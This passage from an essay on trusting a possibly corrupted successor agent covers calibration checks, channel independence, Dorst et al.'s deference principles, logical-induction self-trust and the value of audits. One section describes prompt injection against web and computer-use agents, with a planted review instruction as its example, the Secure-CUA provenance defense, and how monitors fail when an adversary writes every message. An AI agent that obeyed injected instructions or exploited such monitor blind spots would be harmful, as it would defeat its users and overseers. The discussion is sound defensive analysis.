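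To use the test, a parent that sees only the successor's estimates of utility also has to know the range of possible utilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, can be the likely result of correct updating if the possible outcomes are extreme enough.

The random tamperer also passes this test. Augenblick and Rabin point out that an agent's beliefs will pass if they would be correct for some other source of evidence. They suggest adding the true outcome to the end of the record, which exposes many such cases. If the successor is later told whether each machine was sound, its total movement should average 0.24, the initial uncertainty, but with the random tamperer it averages 0.54.

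The parent can also use outcomes more simply, by checking the successor's calibration. After a green reading, the successor is 93.1% confident that the machine is sound, so 6.9% of the machines it runs should be faulty. The random tamperer raises that share to 40%. If the parent checks ten machines that ran and raises the alarm when three or more were faulty, it catches the tamperer 83% of the time and raises a false alarm on an honest sensor 2.7% of the time. For the sensor that is stuck 20% of the time, about 54 runs are enough, which takes about 80 rounds, compared with 200 for counting greens.

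The condition of a stopped machine is never observed, so calibration alone can't detect false reds. Counting greens provides the missing information. If green appears in 58% of rounds and 93.1% of the machines that show it are sound, then a sound machine runs in 54% of all rounds and a faulty one in 4%. Delegation was therefore worth 46 on average across those rounds, whatever happened inside the sensor, but this result covers only past rounds.

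### Every check needs a channel

The parent also learns the outcomes through a channel. If the adversary controls the log of outcomes too, it can record that 93.1% of the machines that ran were sound, and the calibration test will pass. The parent could send an inspector to check the log, but the inspector's report also has to reach it through a channel. Test machines have the same problem, because the parent has to learn through some channel that they are faulty.

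Adding more checks can't end this regress. Everitt and colleagues note that their impossibility result also applies to decoupled feedback. Without some limit on corruption, an agent can't tell whether its observations are all true or all false in a consistent way. Al-Eryani reaches a similar conclusion about monitors that supervise AI agents by reading only their messages. If an adversary can write all those messages, the monitor can't tolerate any corruption, however well it detects honest mistakes.

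But the parent can detect tampering without proving that any particular channel is uncorrupted. If it can assume that the sensor and the outcome log are not both corrupt, a persistent mismatch between them reveals tampering, though not which one is corrupt. With three channels and at most one corrupt, the parent can also tell which one is wrong, apart from ordinary errors. These assumptions are easier to justify than the claim that the sensor is uncorrupted, because they allow any one channel to fail.

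The parent has to justify any assumption that the channels are independent with evidence from outside the record, since channels may agree because they are all uncorrupted or because one adversary controls them all. The best evidence is about how the channels work, such as whether the sensor and the log use different hardware, networks and passwords, and whether the people who maintain one have access to the other. This evidence also reaches the parent through channels, so it can support the assumption but not prove it. A parent that can't assume even limited independence has no reason to let the readings affect its decision.

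### Provenance rules for AI agents

Some protections for current AI agents rely on a limited premise of this kind. An agent that reads web pages may treat a stranger's text as an instruction, a weakness that *LLM agents security duality* calls instruction boundary collapse. Provenance rules restrict what the agent may do with information based on its source.

*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) applies such rules to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its system separates an application's own controls from outside content such as reviews and advertisements. Before reading any outside content, the system writes a short program that fixes which questions it will ask about that content and how it may use the answers. If a user asks it to copy a customer review into a product's description, and the review contains an instruction to paste it into the title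 instead, that instruction can't change where the text goes. The system also hides outside content when it decides where to click, so a misleading advertisement can't redirect its clicks.

The guarantee assumes that the system labels as untrusted all content an attacker might control, and that the attacker hasn't compromised the underlying software. On 400 ordinary web tasks, the protected agent succeeded 53.55% of the time, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected one. These trials measured how the protection affected task success and included no attacks.

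Provenance rules limit the effects of false information, but they don't correct it. If a claim in the review is false, the agent will still repeat it. Proof that a reading came from the right sensor has the same limitation. Al-Eryani gives the example of a handset that accurately reports a network condition its owner created on purpose, and the report passes every cryptographic check. If the machine's sensor measured heat, someone could cool a faulty machine just before each reading and obtain an authentic green reading.

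## Deciding which of the successor's judgments to accept

A parent that has added channels and tests may still face some risk of corruption, so it has to decide what to do with the successor's conclusions. It can adopt the successor's estimate as its own expectation. Or it can accept the successor's decision, which only requires that acting on the estimate turns out at least as well as what the parent would otherwise do.

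The naive successor whose sensor is stuck on green 20% of the time gives an estimate of 79.3, which is 29.9 too high. A parent that used this estimate to price or insure the machine would make an expensive mistake. But delegation is still worth 32.8, so the parent should accept the successor's decision even though it should reject the estimate.

### Deference as a preference about who decides

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, build a theory of deference on decisions. They call the probabilities that an agent might defer to an "expert", and they compare deferring to granting a power of attorney. Their principle, Value, requires that for any set of options the agent expects at least as much from the expert's choice as from any option it could fix itself:

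$$E_0[U_S] \ge E_0[U_a] \quad \text{for every option } a.$$

Here $E_0$ is the parent's expectation, and S is whichever option the successor chooses. The utilities are the parent's, so the principle assumes that the successor pursues the parent's goals.

The parent can satisfy Value without knowing what the successor will believe. *Reflective Bayesianism* gives the example of someone who can't factor large numbers but has good reason to trust a program that can. That person may prefer the program's probabilities to their own before seeing any of them.

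Checking every possible decision would be endless, so Dorst and colleagues look for an equivalent condition on the estimates themselves. They call it Total Trust:

$$E_0[X \mid E_1(X) \ge t] \ge t.$$

Let $E_1(X)$ be the successor's estimate of a quantity X. Total Trust requires that if the parent learns only that $E_1(X)$ is at least t, its own estimate of X should also be at least t. This must hold for every X and every number t. Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust and Value are equivalent when there are finitely many possibilities.

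One half of the proof shows how a failure of trust can lead to a bad decision. Suppose that when the expert's estimate of X is at least t, the agent expects X to be worth less than t. Someone can then offer a choice between X and a fixed payment that is less than t but more than the agent expects X to be worth. The expert will take X whenever its estimate is at least t, but the agent expects to do better by always taking the payment.

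The naive successor fails Total Trust in this way. When it estimates the value of running the machine at 79.3 or more, the parent estimates it at only 49.4. Suppose the value of running the machine falls by 60. After green, the successor runs the machine because it estimates the value at 79.3 − 60 = 19.3, but the parent's estimate is 49.4 − 60 = −10.6. Green appears 66.4% of the time, so delegation loses 7.0 on average.

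A bookmaker could make that loss certain. Before the light comes on, the bookmaker offers to take over all the gains and losses from the successor's decision for a fee of 7. The parent expects the decision to lose slightly more than 7, so it accepts and is down 7 whatever happens. Dorst and colleagues show that such bets are possible exactly when Value fails. The parent can avoid them by stopping the machine when running costs 60 more.

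### A successor that doubts itself

If a successor is sure of its own probabilities, and the parent considers every possible decision, Value holds exactly when Reflection does. Value would therefore add little if every successor were like this. The two differ for what Dorst and colleagues call a modest expert, one that is not certain that its own opinions are the ones worth deferring to.

A successor can doubt its sensor and still not be modest, meaning unsure whether its probabilities are the ones its evidence supports. An informed successor that allows for a stuck light and arrives at 0.831 can be sure that 0.831 is the right credence given its reading. The difficulty begins if the corruption may have reached its memory, because then it can't tell whether its probabilities fit its evidence.

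Reflection can't hold for a modest expert, one that is uncertain what its own probabilities are. If the parent learns exactly what those probabilities are, adopting them would mean adopting the expert's doubt about them, which the parent has just resolved. Dorst's *Evidence* illustrates this with a panel of two people, one of whom is the expert. Imani is certain that she is the expert, while the other panellist thinks it equally likely to be either of them. If someone learns that the expert is 50% confident that Imani is the expert, they should conclude that she isn't, because Imani would have been certain.

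A popular repair, New Reflection, has the agent adopt the opinions that the expert would hold after learning the same thing:

$$P_0(A \mid P_1 = \rho) = \rho(A \mid P_1 = \rho),$$

where ρ is a complete set of probabilities. Dorst and colleagues accept this as necessary for deference but show that it isn't enough. In terms of the machine, their counterexample is a successor that is 20% confident of soundness when the machine is sound and 80% confident when it is faulty. Anyone who learns which credence it has can work out the machine's condition, and so could the successor if it learned this. New Reflection therefore holds. Yet this successor is an anti-expert, which runs every faulty machine and stops every sound one, so delegation is worth −80. If half of all machines were sound, its average credence would also match the parent's.

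Suppose instead that the successor is 90% confident of soundness when the machine is sound and 20% confident when it is faulty, but can't tell which credence it has. A parent that saw the 90% would be certain the machine was sound, so the successor's confidence is too low. But its decisions are still perfect, because it runs every sound machine and no faulty one. Delegation is therefore worth 60, the most any successor could achieve.

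Dorst and colleagues work out how much an expert can doubt itself and still deserve deference. Each set of probabilities the expert might have must be an average of the other sets it might have and the probabilities it would have if it learned that this set was its own. The agent's own probabilities must also be an average of the sets the expert might have.

The helpful successor meets this condition. When the machine is sound, learning its own credence would make it certain of soundness, and 0.9 is a weighted average of 1 and 0.2. The anti-expert fails because its 0.2 doesn't lie between 1 and 0.8. Doubt may therefore move a successor's credence towards the one it would have in the other case, but not past it. The condition also requires a successor that is certain of something to be certain that this certainty is warranted. A successor fails if it is sure the machine is sound but suspects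 that tampering produced its certainty.

Total Trust avoids the problem with Reflection because it uses thresholds. As Dorst explains, learning that an expert's credence in a claim is exactly 50% can be evidence against the claim, because the credence might have been higher, but learning that the credence is at least 50% should not count against the claim.

Dorst's own version of the principle covered only credences in claims, including conditional ones, and he conjectured that it was equivalent to Value. Dorst and colleagues found a counterexample with three possibilities, in which a bet pays 29, −3 and −13 respectively. The expert would expect to profit from the bet under every set of probabilities it might have. The agent assigns the three possibilities probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, so it expects to lose 0.26. The agent satisfies Dorst's principle but shouldn't let the expert decide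 whether to bet. A parent that has checked only the successor's credences may therefore miss decisions it shouldn't delegate.

### Trust that covers only some decisions

Most experts deserve deference on only some questions. For example, people defer to a weather forecaster about rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. Dorst and colleagues therefore limit Value to decisions whose outcomes depend only on the answer to a given question, and Total Trust to quantities determined by that answer.

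Once deference is limited in this way, Total Trust can hold without Reflection even if the expert has no doubts about itself. Suppose there are four equally likely cases, and a claim is true in the first two. The expert is certain the claim is true in the first case, 60% confident in it in the second and third, and certain it is false in the fourth. When the expert's credence is exactly 60%, the claim is true only half the time, so the agent shouldn't adopt that number. But when the expert's credence is at least 60%, the claim is true in two cases out of three, so the agent can be at least 60% confident too.

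The agent should let this expert decide whether to pay 55 for a ticket that pays 100 if the claim is true. The expert buys the ticket in three of the four cases and wins in two of them, for an average gain of 8.75 over all four. Without the expert, the agent would expect to lose 5 by buying, so it would decline.

It isn't yet known whether limited Total Trust always justifies delegating every decision about a question. Dorst and colleagues say the converse is easy to prove, and they conjecture that the two are equivalent.

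Total Trust in the naive successor fails even when limited to the question of whether the machine is sound, because when the successor's credence in soundness is at least 0.931, the parent's is only 0.831. The parent therefore needs to limit its trust based on what is at stake. The successor runs the machine on green if the extra cost is below 79.3, but the parent wants it to do so only if the extra cost is below 49.4. Above 79.3, the successor stops every machine, as the parent would. The successor therefore makes a worse choice than the parent only when the extra cost is between 49.4 and 79.3.

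A new option can also end the parent's trust. Suppose there is no extra cost, but the technician who inspects machines for 15 is available. The naive successor never hires the technician, so delegation is still worth 32.8. But the parent could have every machine inspected and run only the sound ones, which is worth 60 − 15 = 45. With a working sensor, delegation would be worth 46, slightly more than inspecting every machine.

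Dorst and colleagues prove that an agent totally trusts an expert's estimate of a quantity exactly when the agent expects that estimate to be more accurate than its own by every reasonable measure. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) gives a simpler proof of the general version, which covers all the expert's opinions together.

A single measure isn't enough, because a good average score in trials doesn't show that a successor can handle every decision. The expected squared error of the naive successor's credence is 0.14, against 0.24 for the parent's fixed credence of 0.6, so by this measure the successor is much more accurate. But when running the machine costs 60 more, it is worth running only if the probability of soundness exceeds 0.867. A measure based mainly on which side of 0.867 a credence falls would favour the parent.

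### A reasoner that trusts its own later beliefs

A similar threshold condition appears in work on mathematical uncertainty, where beliefs change through computation alone. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them daily. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices while risking a limited sum.

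Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor comes to trust its later beliefs. Put roughly, for a statement φ and a probability p,

$$E_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

If a logical inductor supposes that it will later be more than 95% confident of a statement, then under that supposition it is at least about 95% confident of the statement now, even if it currently thinks the statement unlikely. Any shortfall below 95% disappears in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem doesn't say how long this takes, and they call their algorithm impractical.

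The exact theorem uses a gradual threshold because it would be false with a sharp one. For example, a statement could be true exactly when its own probability on a certain later day is below 50%. If its probability that day is 50% or more, the statement is false, so a reasoner who supposes this should reject it. With a gradual threshold, the reasoner can trust its later self in general and still expect it to make mistakes on such paradoxes.

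The inductor learns which statements are true from a stream of proved statements, its evidence channel. The definition requires only that a program can generate the stream and that statements are never withdrawn. The self-trust theorem further assumes that the stream comes from a consistent theory and eventually rules out everything the theory rules out. None of these conditions requires the statements to be true.

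If someone corrupts the stream by adding a false statement that is consistent with the rest of it, the inductor comes to believe the statement, and the self-trust theorem still holds. For example, by Gödel's second theorem, the axioms of ordinary arithmetic remain consistent when we add the false statement that they are inconsistent. An inductor given the axioms and this statement would become confident in the statement and would also trust its later self's confidence in it.

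If the stream ever contains both a statement and its negation, the guarantee no longer holds. The definition values a trader's tickets only in situations that agree with everything proved so far, and no such situations remain. No trader can then count as having exploited the inductor, so any later probabilities would satisfy the definition. The inductor's self-trust is therefore useful to a parent only if the stream is sound, meaning everything in it is true.

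The theorem also concerns a mathematically defined sequence of probabilities, while a parent has to trust a physical machine. A commenter on *Reflective Bayesianism* objects that the theory doesn't specify which physical process will produce the later beliefs, and that the inductor would come to trust its own program only as it might trust any other reliable program. The post's author replies that the mathematical definition settles where the later beliefs come from, and is content to set the remaining philosophical problem aside for now. A parent can't set it aside, because someone may have altered the program the machine is running.

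Self-trust does not automatically extend to a different reasoner. Abram Demski's project at MATS models human scientific and philosophical progress as one inductor and AI progress as another, to study when one should trust the other.

### Choosing what to do with a doubtful successor

The naive successor's parent can accept the successor's decisions, correct its estimates, restrict the decisions it may make, add a second sensor, audit the existing one, or keep the default of stopping every machine. The table compares these options for a sensor with a 20% chance of being permanently stuck on green. It leaves out the price of the second sensor and of the audit.

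| Parent's choice | Value with no extra cost | Value when running costs 60 more |
|---|---|---|
| Stop every machine | 0 | 0 |
| Accept every decision | 32.8 | −7.0 |
| Correct each estimate before acting | 32.8 | 0 |
| Allow only runs with an extra cost below 49.4 | 32.8 | 0 |
| Add an independent second sensor | 47.4 | 17.0 |
| Audit the sensor and stop every machine if it is stuck | 36.8 | 9.0 |

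Accepting every decision is best when the corruption is too small to change which action is right, and when further checks would take more effort than they are worth. Even if correcting the successor's estimate took no extra effort, it would not help, because the successor already makes the best use of its sensor.

Correcting the successor's estimate helps when it changes the action. If running the machine costs 60 more, the parent subtracts 29.9 from the successor's figure of 19.3, gets −10.6 and stops the machine. In effect, the parent decides for itself, using the successor's report as evidence. This is never worse than letting the successor decide if the parent knows how the channel fails and has time to intervene, because the parent can always copy the successor's choice. Delegation is useful mainly when the parent lacks time to intervene.

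A restriction doesn't require the parent to be present, and it needs less information. Suppose the parent knows only that the chance of a stuck sensor is at most 50%. It can't calculate the right correction, but it knows that running after green is worth at least 16.5, so it can allow runs with an extra cost of up to 16.5. But the restriction may forbid some good decisions. If the chance is really 20%, runs with an extra cost between 16.5 and 49.4 are also worth allowing.

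If the second sensor is cheap, adding it is the best choice in both columns. The naive successor then runs the machine only when both lights are green, so a false green from the stuck sensor usually does no harm. The parent should pay up to 14.6 per machine for the second sensor when running the machine has no extra cost, and up to 17.0 when running it costs 60 more. But if a single fault would make both lights stick, the pair is worth only 34.2 with no extra running cost, barely more than a single sensor.

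The default is best when the parent can't limit the corruption, or when every remedy costs more than it would gain. But its caution can be expensive, and with a 20% chance of a stuck sensor and no extra cost, it gives up 32.8 on every machine.

### What an audit is worth

An audit is worth more when the possible tampering is more harmful. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an adversary has inverted the sensor. Delegating without an audit is worth 46 if the sensor is uncorrupted and −80 if it is inverted, which averages to −17, so the parent would do better to stop every machine.

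Now suppose the parent can audit the sensor to find out whether it is inverted, and will stop every machine if it is. Delegation is then worth 0.5 × 46 + 0.5 × 0 = 23 per machine. Without the audit, the parent would have settled for 0, so it should pay up to 23 per machine for the audit. If the sensor's condition doesn't change afterwards, one audit can cover many machines, and an audit that costs 1,000 pays for itself after 44.

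The audit's value depends on w, the parent's estimate of the probability that the sensor has been inverted. If w is below 36.5%, the parent would delegate even without an audit, so the audit is worth 80w because it lets the parent avoid the loss of 80 if the sensor is inverted. If w is higher, the parent would stop every machine without an audit, so the audit helps only if it shows that the sensor is not inverted, and it is worth 46(1 − w). The audit is worth 8 when w is 10% and 4.6 when w is 90%. It is worth the most, 29.2, when w is 36.5% and the parent expects to do equally well by delegating or stopping every machine.

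An imperfect audit can still be worth doing. If w is 50% and the audit misses a share m of inverted sensors, delegating only after a clean result is worth an average of 23 − 40m per audit, counting audits that find tampering. The audit is useless if m is above 57.5%. The audit will also miss an adversary that waits until it is over to tamper with the sensor, so the parent should include that possibility in m.

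The parent could carry out this audit by disconnecting the run command and showing the sensor two machines that the parent knows are faulty. An inverted sensor shows green for both, while an uncorrupted one does so only 1% of the time. If the adversary can't recognise the test machines, the audit is worth 22.8.

The parent could also keep an inverted sensor and have the successor reverse its colours. An inverted sensor used this way is worth 60, so delegation after a perfect audit would be worth 0.5 × 46 + 0.5 × 60 = 53. This relies on the adversary still inverting the readings after the successor starts reversing them. If the adversary notices and switches to honest readings, the successor will run most of the faulty machines and stop most of the sound ones, and delegation will be worth 0.06 × 100 − 0.36 × 200 = −66. Stopping the machines gives up the possible gain of 60, but the outcome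 doesn't depend on what the adversary does next.
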